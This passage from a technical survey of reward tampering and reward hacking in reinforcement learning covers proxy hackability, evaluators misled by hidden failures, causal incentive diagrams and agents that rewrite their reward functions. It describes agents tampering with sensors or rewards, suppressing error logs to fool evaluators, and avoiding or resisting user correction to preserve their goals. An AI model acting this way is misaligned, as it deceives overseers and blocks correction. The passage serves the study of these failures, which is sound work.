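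Two states have to be corrupt because good states must remain common. If only state 10 were corrupt, two of the ten states would be worth 0.1, which is one more than the assumption permits, so the construction also raises state 1. The safe states don't help the agent, because the construction gives them all the lowest reward. The proof for the Bayesian agent needs its prior to favour a single state once the agent has seen all the readings. Almost all priors do this, although some very even ones do not.

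An agent that picked a risky state at random would have a better guarantee. The intended rewards of the ten states average at least 0.55, so its expected regret is at most 0.45 per step. *Quantilisation* builds on this idea by having an agent pick at random among options with high observed reward. The same paper proves that quantilisation does better than either agent under these assumptions. But random choice has the advantage only in the worst case. If the agent gives world B a probability $p$ and world A the rest, staying in state 10 has an expected regret of $0.9p$, which is below 0.45 when $p$ is below one half.

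How much Theorem 16 matters in practice therefore depends on whether corruption tends to occur in the states an agent prefers. This can happen without an adversary, because an agent that searches for the highest reading will tend to find states with inflated readings. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in a gridworld with a goal tile worth 0.9 and a corrupt tile where the observed reward is 1 and the intended reward is 0. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. After a million steps, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average intended reward was less than 0.01. But this agent was maximising observed reward. A Bayesian agent whose prior reflected how often very high readings are false could have discounted the corrupt tile.

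### Restricting the corruption

One trustworthy observation can sometimes resolve an ambiguity that unlimited ordinary experience would leave open. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the mirror worlds into a game with two buttons, exactly one of which gives a point. After four rounds the reported results reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result. Nik Khah then adds an independent record of the true result of one later round. If it matches the scorekeeper's report, the buttons swapped. A single check is enough only because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. Without that assumption, the record would confirm the report for that round only.

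Supplying such evidence does not ensure that a learner uses it. Nik Khah gave the game to several language models, including Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen identified the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also answered "lying" in 38% of the games where nothing had changed and the record confirmed that the scorekeeper was honest. It made no mistakes on these games when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the question. The models had to reply with one letter and no written reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to models that reason before they answer.

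Another approach is to limit how many readings are wrong. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an adversary who replaces each reading with probability $\varepsilon$, so that most readings are right even in the worst state. The paper proves that a learner's worst-case error is still at least of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Some error is therefore unavoidable, but it shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does. A simple example shows where the square root comes from. In one world the reward is always 0. In another it is 10 once in every hundred steps and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.1. An adversary who can replace 1% of readings ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) can make the first world look exactly like the second by inserting 10s. The learner then cannot tell whether the true average is 0 or 0.1, a difference of $\sqrt{0.01}$.

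*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) describes related work in which the adversary can alter losses (rewards with the sign reversed) and the effects of actions only up to a fixed total. Limits on the fraction of false readings or on their total suit occasional faults better than tampering. A robot that stays in the shower gets a false reading at every step, so neither stays small.

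### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The mirror world requires an extreme difference between observed and intended rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that much smaller differences also cause problems. They ask when optimising a stand-in reward, or *proxy*, can never lower the intended reward. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises one never lowers the other.

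In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot's choices aren't random. But a robot that can choose at random could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic nine times in ten, which on average earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 in intended reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 in both. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks these two policies in the opposite order to the intended reward.

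Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Suppose the available policies include at least one policy together with all small variations of it. Then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

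where $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore increases fastest in one fixed direction in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in the counts raises one sum and lowers the other.

Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since these sets also contain small variations, but considering a finite list of policies does. Skalse and colleagues show that for any intended reward there is then an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so along a line it can only rise, fall or stay constant, and no proxy can partly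 agree with the intended reward.

This result bears on tampering because the observed and intended rewards may agree perfectly for all policies that never tamper. But a small change to such a policy can give some tampering action a positive probability. Once these changed policies are available, the theorem applies, and agreement on untampered behaviour no longer makes the observed reward safe to optimise.

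The theorem does not establish how large the disagreement is or whether training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks washing dishes above solving climate change, but a robot is unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

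Positive results are possible if small disagreements are allowed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem about errors in an agent's predictions of what its actions will do, and also gives a condition under which those errors can cause only small misrankings. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any action. If the agent's effective planning horizon is shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ steps, no policy can beat another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the predicted world and lose to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the true one. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the maximum reward for one step, this limit is 100 steps.

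Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict a standard. They assume instead that the proxy has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the intended reward on the states and actions that some existing *base policy* visits. If a new policy raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, then the intended reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

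standard deviations, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.5. If the base policy never tampers, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that does, so the guarantee covers only policies that don't tamper either. To use it, designers must also know something about the correlation between their proxy and a reward that they cannot measure directly.

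### Feedback from people who see only part of the world

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a less arbitrary kind of corruption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, and the agent trains on a reward model fitted to their choices. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of a person preferring run 1 to run 2 depends only on the difference in value, $G(1) - G(2)$. If people see everything that happens, enough comparisons reveal all these differences and so determine $G$ up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

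In practice people may see only a log file. They then form a belief about what happened and compare the expected values of the runs under that belief. A training method that ignores their partial view learns how good each run looks to them. Suppose an agent has to install some software and can suppress the error messages if the installation fails. A visible failure has a value of $-5$. A hidden one has a value of $-(5 + c)$, where $c > 0$ because nobody can fix it straight away. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks that the agent hid a failure with probability $p$, and otherwise that it never attempted the installation, which has a value of 0. An empty log therefore looks better than a visible failure whenever $p(5 + c) < 5$. If $c = 1$, hiding a failure looks better unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

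Lang and colleagues then suppose that the learner knows exactly what evaluators see and what they believe. This removes the error just described, but the feedback can still leave the goal undetermined. In the same example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Say the evaluator gives suppression a probability of 0.1. The comparisons then fix only the average

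$$0.9 \times (\text{value with messages on}) + 0.1 \times (\text{value with messages suppressed}).$$

If the second value rises by 9 and the first falls by 1, this average and all the evaluator's choices stay the same. Even with unlimited feedback, a learner could therefore conclude that suppressing error messages is very valuable.

Let $\mathbf B$ be the matrix that turns the values of runs into the values evaluators expect after seeing the runs' observations. In general, feedback determines $G$ up to a constant and up to adding any $G'$ that satisfies $\mathbf B G' = 0$ and is a sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. It resembles the freedom to choose among tampering-extended objectives, since adding $G'$ can change the value of hidden behaviour without changing the feedback. This ambiguity exists even though the learner knows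 exactly how the feedback goes wrong, whereas the ambiguity in the no-free-lunch theorem arises because the corruption is unknown and unrestricted.

Some environments have no ambiguity. In another installation example, the runs that evaluators can identify from the log determine the value of every state but one, and the average for an unclear log then determines the last. Without ambiguity, small mistakes about what evaluators believe cause only small mistakes about values.

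Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features of a run, such as a successful grasp, because a learner cannot realistically know the evaluator's beliefs about every possible run. In the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, a learner that knows the evaluator believed the grasp was real can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the misleading pose. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs about what they are shown cover, in combination, all the features that can occur. If evaluators never believed they were seeing a certain kind of tampering, this condition would fail, and their feedback would not determine that tampering's value. However, the framework allows designers to show evaluators simulated situations, which could include tampering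 that the evaluators recognise.

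## When does tampering help an agent reach its goal?

Training rewards may leave an agent's goal undetermined, but we can still assume a goal and work out what would serve it. If an agent maximises its observed reward, whether tampering helps it depends on what its actions can influence and what its reward depends on. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent has reason to bring about because it helps achieve what the agent is optimising. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph we can use to check for instrumental goals one variable at a time.

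### How the diagrams work

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the diagrams with a fitness app. The app recommends a daily calorie intake, and its objective is the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the app receives only a step count from a tracker.

Each variable in this story becomes a node in the graph. The recommended intake is a *decision node*, usually a square. Fitness is a *utility node*, usually a diamond, and stands for what the agent is trying to maximise. Activity and the step count are *chance nodes*, usually circles, which cover everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable may directly influence another. An arrow into a decision is an *information link*, usually dotted, and shows what the agent knows when it decides. The fitness app's diagram is

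$$\text{activity} \to \text{step count} \dashrightarrow \text{intake} \to \text{fitness}, \qquad \text{activity} \to \text{fitness}.$$

Each missing arrow is an assumption. For example, the diagram has no arrow from intake to activity, so it assumes that eating more or less does not change how much the user moves. The arrows may never form a loop. To calculate anything, we must also supply a probability distribution for every node except the decision. At the decision node, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected total utility, and that policy may depend only on what the information links provide.

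### The path test

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a variable $X$ only if its decision can affect $X$ and $X$ can affect its utility. In the graph, some path must follow the arrows from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the fitness example, the app cannot have an instrumental goal to influence the user's activity. It would do better if the user exercised more, but its decision cannot affect how much they exercise.

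*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, for instance, the system might gain by stirring up strong emotions. Designers can't easily stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so the path disappears.

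Tampering with something helps an agent only if the agent can affect that thing and the thing can affect whether the agent reaches its goal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues consider a question-answering system that earns reward when its predictions come true. If people trust the system, a prediction that a company will go bankrupt may frighten investors and cause the bankruptcy. One proposed remedy is to toss a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns reward for accuracy. The system therefore can't increase its reward by influencing people, because they read its answer only when the reward is fixed at zero.

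*Agent Incentives* also gives a formal definition of the incentive behind an instrumental goal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if changing the first copy alone would change the agent's expected utility. In symbols, let $\mathcal U$ be the agent's total utility, and let $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ be its total utility if $X$ behaved as though the decision had been $d$ while everything else followed the actual decision. The incentive exists in a situation where the agent has information $i$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

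$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U_{X_d} \mid i] \neq \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal U \mid i].$$

For diagrams with one decision, *Agent Incentives* proves that the path test is *sound*, which means that without a path there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If no path runs through $X$, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the utility. In the first case, $X$ takes the same value whichever decision we imagine, and in the second, its value makes no difference to the utility. The two expectations are therefore equal in both cases.

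The test is also *complete*, which means that wherever there is a path, some choice of probabilities produces the incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) proves this with a construction in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ behaved as though the decision had been 0, that 0 would pass down the path and the utility would be 0.

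Completeness guarantees that no other test that uses only the arrows could rule out more incentives than this one. A path can still produce no incentive, because an arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another, and under the actual probabilities it might not. A diagram can therefore prove that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present.

### The path through the reward function

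In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw the diagram for an agent that can alter its reward function. The action $A_1$ affects the next state $S_2$, and the reward $R_2$ depends on that state. The action can also affect $\Theta_2$, the settings of the reward function in force at the next step, and $R_2$ depends on those too. Two paths therefore lead to the same reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

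The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the state of the world, since the user benefits from that state and rarely from the settings. But an ordinary reward maximiser adds up the rewards whether they come from changing the state or the settings. The settings also carry over from one step to the next, so a single change at $\Theta_2$ can raise $R_3$ and every later reward.

An example shows what the second path does and does not establish. Suppose an agent can either deliver a diamond or rewrite its reward function. The original function gives a reward of 1 if the agent delivers a diamond and 0 otherwise, while the rewritten function gives a fixed reward whatever happens. The table shows the result of applying the formal definition for two values of that fixed reward.

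| Rewritten function pays | Best action | Reward | Reward if only the function followed the other action | Reward if only the state followed the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | deliver | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the rewritten function gives a reward of 3, the agent rewrites it. The agent would lose its whole reward if the original function were restored, so it has an incentive to control the function. Delivering the diamond as well would not increase the reward, so the agent no longer has an incentive to do the task, even though the diagram still contains the path through the state.

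When the rewritten function gives a reward of 0.5, the agent delivers the diamond. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the reward function, because changing the function would change its reward, but it now does better by leaving the function alone. The diagram is the same in both cases, so a path through the reward function doesn't show whether the agent would gain by changing the function or by protecting it. Protecting the function can also be tampering if the user is trying to correct it.

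On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent can avoid the user's correction and can also flip a setting itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal reward maximiser gets both settings to $+1$ and then collects both rocks and diamonds. More generally, they claim only that such an agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. They note that tampering cannot increase the reward if the implemented function already gives the maximum in every state.

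### The path through the inputs

Input tampering adds a step to the path. The reward function now sees an observation $O_t$ instead of the state itself. The observation depends on the state and on a variable $\Theta^O_t$, which describes how the sensors turn the state into an observation. For a camera, $\Theta^O_t$ would cover whether something is stuck to the lens. The tampering path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

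Honest work leads to reward along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. Tampering leads to reward through the same observation, $O_2$, so a reward function that depends only on $O_2$ cannot distinguish between the two.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the board. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to part of a camera lens. To get the highest reward, the agent fills all four positions with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area without moving a real diamond.

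An agent that covers its camera's view with pictures may act worse if it uses the same camera to find its way, because it can no longer see rocks, walls or real diamonds. In the diagram, this drawback appears as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues note that the drawback disappears if the reward function has its own sensor, so the overall incentive to tamper is then stronger. Giving the reward function a separate camera therefore removes one of the agent's reasons to keep the picture accurate, unless the agent cannot reach that camera.

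### When the agent only wants information

Sometimes a path from a variable to the reward gives the agent no reason to falsify anything. If every such path runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental goal for that variable is to make it more informative about something else.

The step count in the fitness app is such a variable, because it affects fitness only by changing what the app recommends. Suppose the user is equally likely to be active or sedentary, and the right recommendation produces a fitness of 1 and the wrong one 0. With an accurate tracker, the app achieves 1. With a tracker that always reports high activity, it can only guess, and achieves 0.5 on average. If the tracker reports the opposite of the truth and the app knows this, the app can reverse its recommendations and achieve 1 again. Readings, whether high or low, benefit the app only by helping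 it tell active users from sedentary ones.

If the designers rewarded the app for the step count itself, the count would directly affect the reward, and a tracker stuck on a high number would be ideal for the app. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues distinguish such incentives for direct control from incentives for information. A variable can have both. The shared camera's picture, for example, guides the agent's actions and also directly determines its reward.

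An agent has an incentive to improve information only if the information is useful as well as available. If the app also receives an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone, the estimate adds nothing to the step count, so improving it would be pointless. But an incentive for information can be harmful. An app that would benefit from more accurate activity data might also benefit from following its user with a camera.

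In both tampering diagrams, a path runs from the sensitive variable to the reward without passing through a later action, so the exception does not apply. Some proposed remedies have the agent judge plans by the current reward function, which removes the direct path. Others have the agent treat rewards as evidence about the goal, which leaves only paths through its own actions.

### When a missing path gives false reassurance

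A missing path in the diagram shows that an agent has no incentive to tamper only if the diagram is accurate. Designers who believe that their reward program is out of reach will draw no arrow from the agent's actions to the program, and the test will find no incentive to tamper. If the agent then discovers a bug like the one in Super Mario, the theorem is still true, but the diagram was wrong. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that someone must know the causal structure in advance, but notes that much of it follows from the designers' own choices. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for constructing a diagram automatically, but it requires a causal graph and a statement of what has value as inputs.

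An older, broader test is more useful against this kind of mistake. It picks out any variable the agent would benefit from controlling, whether or not its actions can affect that variable. Carey and colleagues criticise this test for exaggerating the incentives that shape behaviour. For example, a chess program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, but it can't make that happen. The exaggeration is helpful, however, for deciding what to protect. The test picks out the reward program whenever the reward depends on it, which gives designers a reason to guard the program even if they see no way for the agent to reach it.

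Even when the diagram's arrows are correct, the single-decision test can mislead if other components are also being trained. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an *actor-critic* system, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the critic's utility is how well its scores predict the reward. No path runs from the actor's action through the reward to the actor's utility, so the test finds no incentive for the actor to control the reward. But the critic learns to give high scores to actions that bring high reward, so the actor behaves as if the reward were its goal. The test misses this because it assumes that everything else stays fixed, while the critic adapts.

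The tampering diagrams also contain many actions, whereas the theorem covers one decision. With a single agent, we can treat choosing a whole policy as one decision, but the analysis then no longer shows which action carries which incentive. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these authors, has published a complete test for the value of information in some diagrams with several decisions.

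An agent can also tamper without any incentive to do so. The definition ignores side effects, so an agent that has nothing to gain from a setting tile may still step on it because it lies on the shortest route. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a separate "impact incentive" that includes such side effects. Carey and colleagues also warn that if two variables nearly always move together, an incentive to control one may produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other, and removing only one of the paths achieves little.

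### From incentives to behaviour

Diagrams give yes-or-no answers, but designers usually also want to know how much an agent would gain from tampering, which requires numbers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyses a fully specified model with an action that fixes every later reward at a level above anything honest work can earn. Tampering then beats every alternative, but only because the paper assumes such a high level. In the diamond example, lowering the level from 3 to 0.5 reversed the result.

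Even exact numbers show only what would benefit an agent with the assumed utility. A trained system may have a different goal or fail to notice its opportunities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a separate empirical question whether a learned system recognises such an incentive and acts on it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software assistants, that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it never enters the agent's decision problem, however well someone describes it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of why an agent chose its policy, which it distinguishes from whether optimal policies would benefit from control. It shows that the same graphical test applies to both, so a missing path also rules out the intention, provided the diagram contains the agent's actual utility.

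That condition is hard to check. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an AI's behaviour follows a causal model of the world and proves bounds on what observers can infer about its decisions. The difficulty also affects designs that pass the path test. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the test to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a short-sighted training method. Ordinary training has paths from an action through all later states to later rewards, and their method removes those paths. They note that this removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates but does not guarantee that the trained agent will avoid tampering. If developers have also given the model a character, it may pursue goals that appear nowhere in the diagram.

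## Does judging plans by the current reward function remove the incentive?

An ordinary reward maximiser can gain by rewriting its reward function because it scores plans by the reward it expects to receive, including reward from the rewritten function. In a design that Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent predicts what each plan would do to the world and scores that prediction with its current reward function. Rewriting the function so that it always gives a reward of 3 adds nothing to a plan's score, because the agent doesn't use the rewritten function for scoring.

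At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of the first sum below, and a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ only in a subscript. The function $\Theta_k$ was already in force when the agent chose its action, so the action cannot change it. The agent can still change later functions, but they no longer appear in the sum. To compute this sum, the agent needs a model that predicts future states and a reward function that it can apply to those predictions, and an agent that learns only from the rewards it receives has neither.

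### Where the idea comes from

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. While it works on its ordinary problems, the program also searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is, and it makes the rewrite if it finds one. Leaving the code as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the program does not simply take the first small improvement. The proofs use the program's present utility function, so before replacing that function with one that is always satisfied, the program would have to prove that the replacement is useful by the old function. The drawback is that the program passes up any improvement it cannot prove.

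The rule protects the utility function but not necessarily the reward. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is the expected sum of reward inputs from outside the machine. If the machine could prove that rewiring this input would raise the sum, the rule would favour rewiring it.

Stephen Omohundro argued more generally in 2008, without mathematics, that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goal from changing, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future self still pursues it. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that agents trained on rewards will alter their surroundings to get the reward without doing what their designers wanted. He suggested that an agent should instead apply a utility function to its own record of actions and observations, and learn which of several candidate functions to weight most heavily.

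*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proved a version of Omohundro's claim. Hibbard's agent chooses an action and a successor policy at every step, and changes policy only for a strict improvement. If it did change, the successor would have to do better after some sequence of events, judged by the agent's current standards. Both policies get the same utility from events up to that point, so the successor's advantage must come from a better choice later. But the original policy already makes the best choice available at that later point, so the advantage cannot exist. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program.

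### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked which agents would rewrite themselves if they could do so without limit. In one of their models, every action also selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. They measured an agent's performance by its original utility function, even if that function had since changed, and compared three ways of valuing a plan.

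| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one in force by then | either | rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | indifferent to rewriting |
| Realistic | the present one | the rewritten one | makes only harmless rewrites |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

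The hedonistic agent types the command. Its total utility is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest that any plan could reach, no matter how it plays afterwards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, although it might also not mind being shut down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts the worse outcome, self-preservation, for agents that maximise the reward they receive. Such an agent adds up rewards to the end of time, so the mere prospect of tampering later gives it a reason to preserve itself now.

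The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep choosing moves as it does now, whatever it types. It therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a rewrite, and an optimal agent may choose either. It has no reason to choose a rewrite that ruins its chess, but it could choose one by accident.

The realistic agent foresees that after typing the command it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. That is worse by its present utility function, so it doesn't type the command. According to the theorem for this agent, if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later gives itself also acts optimally by the original utility function in all the situations that actually arise. Hibbard had shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem applies to every optimal policy, and it still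 allows useful rewrites, such as one that makes the agent compute faster.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since the agent predicts its future correctly and judges it by the same function that measures performance. If that function is wrong, the agent will resist anyone who tries to correct it. If the function is supposed to improve as the agent learns, the agent will want to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out input tampering. The agent could alter the chess program to report wins that never happened while leaving its utility function unchanged.

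The theorem requires perfect optimisation too. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the value that such an agent loses from step $t$ onwards, compared with an agent that hasn't rewritten itself, is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

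With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent can achieve at most 100. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case loss starts at 0.01 and reaches the full 100 after about 920 steps. The loss can grow this much because discounting makes a complete disaster 920 steps away count for only about 0.01 at step 1, so a rewrite that leads to it is still within the agent's margin of error.

Mistakes about the goal do not accumulate in this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most about 2 of the 100, however much time has passed, because it never adopts a goal that is worse by its own standards. Both figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent as it runs.

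### Planning for a changed reward function

Users often need to change a reward function, and an agent that always judges by the current one may then act against its own earlier plans. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area until the user corrects the reward function, then push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistent* behaviour. They distinguish *TI-considering* agents, which take it into account when planning, from *TI-ignoring* agents, which don't. These correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of the 2016 paper.

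A TI-considering agent plans backwards from the last step. It works out what it would do then under each reward function it might have, uses the answer to work out the step before, and continues back to the present. It scores the resulting futures with its current reward function. If the user will change that function, the agent predicts that its later self will pursue something else, which usually scores badly under the current one. In the diagram, the agent's first action affects the next reward function, which affects its second action, which affects a state that the first function scores. This path gives the agent a reason to keep its reward function as it is.

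A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will choose every later action by its current reward function, without predicting what its future reward functions will be. It then takes the first step of the best plan. If the user changes the function, the agent makes its next plan with the new one. In its planning, later reward functions do not affect the reward it is trying to obtain, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to make agents indifferent to interruptions.

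### What each agent does on the board

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld shows how much this difference matters. The run starts with the wrong settings, $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds. The table gives the reward per step for three outcomes, assuming the two goal cells have room for all three objects.

| Outcome | Final settings (rock, diamond) | Observed reward | Score by the initial function | Intended reward |
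|---|---|---|---|---|
| User corrects the function; agent brings one diamond | $-1, +1$ | 1 | $-1$ | 1 |
| Agent avoids the user; brings two rocks | $+1, -1$ | 2 | 2 | $-2$ |
| Agent sets both to $+1$; brings all three objects | $+1, +1$ | 3 | 1 | $-1$ |

An ordinary reward maximiser chooses the last outcome. Under the initial reward function, that outcome is worth only 1, because the diamond cancels one of the rocks.

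The TI-considering agent therefore doesn't tamper with its reward function and leaves the setting tiles alone. But it also walks around the user, who would correct the mistake in that function, because a correction would lead its later self to bring the diamond, which is worth $-1$ by the initial function. The mistake remains, and the agent brings two rocks. By the intended reward, this is the worst of the three outcomes, below even the ordinary reward maximiser's.

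The TI-ignoring agent also plans to bring two rocks. The shortest way to either rock crosses the user's tile, and going around takes two extra steps. A TI-considering agent goes around, but a TI-ignoring agent has nothing to gain from the detour, so it walks over the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent makes a new plan and brings the diamond.

This good result depends partly on the layout. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would walk straight to the rocks, and the user would never correct its reward function. In practice, users of such an agent need to be able to reach it themselves.

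If the initial reward function had been right, both agents would have brought the diamond, and the TI-considering agent would also have protected the function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore leave designers to choose between the two agents according to whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to be able to change it.

### Three assumptions

The argument that these agents have no reason to tamper, beyond the TI-considering agent's wish to preserve its function, relies on three assumptions.

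The reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read it. Suppose a trading partner inspects the agent's code and cooperates only with agents that value cooperation. The agent might then rewrite its reward function to win the partner's trust, because the partner's help would score well by its current reward function. A TI-ignoring agent could have this incentive too, since the rewrite changes the world directly.

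The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will change. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may tamper to learn something. For instance, an agent that wants to know whether anyone is supervising a room could alter its reward function and see whether someone changes it back. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, because their plans never include looking at future reward functions.

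Finally, the function must be *state-based*. Its value at step $t$ may depend on the state of the world, $S_t$, but not on which reward function is installed, $\Theta_t$. A function that rewards or punishes the agent for having changed the installed reward function breaks this rule. Everitt, Filan and colleagues make a similar assumption about their utility functions. They consider it an advantage that their theorem needs no penalty for self-modification, because it would be hard to write a penalty that spared useful modifications.

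### When the current function rewards tampering

It is easy to see on the board what happens without the third assumption. Suppose the reward function also pays a bonus of 5 at every step when both settings are at $+1$. Only the agent can bring this combination about, because the user always sets rocks to $-1$. The current function at step $k$ now scores step $t$ as

$$R(S_t;\Theta_k) + 5B(\Theta_t),$$

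where $B(\Theta_t)$ is 1 if both settings are at $+1$ and 0 otherwise.

Starting from the initial reward function, an agent that leaves the settings alone can get 2 per step for two rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects 7 if it flips the diamond setting, because it plans to bring two rocks and collect the bonus. The TI-considering agent foresees that its later self will add the diamond, so it expects 6. Both expect more than 2, so both tamper. If the user corrects the settings first, the weights for rocks and diamonds change but the bonus doesn't, so the incentive remains.

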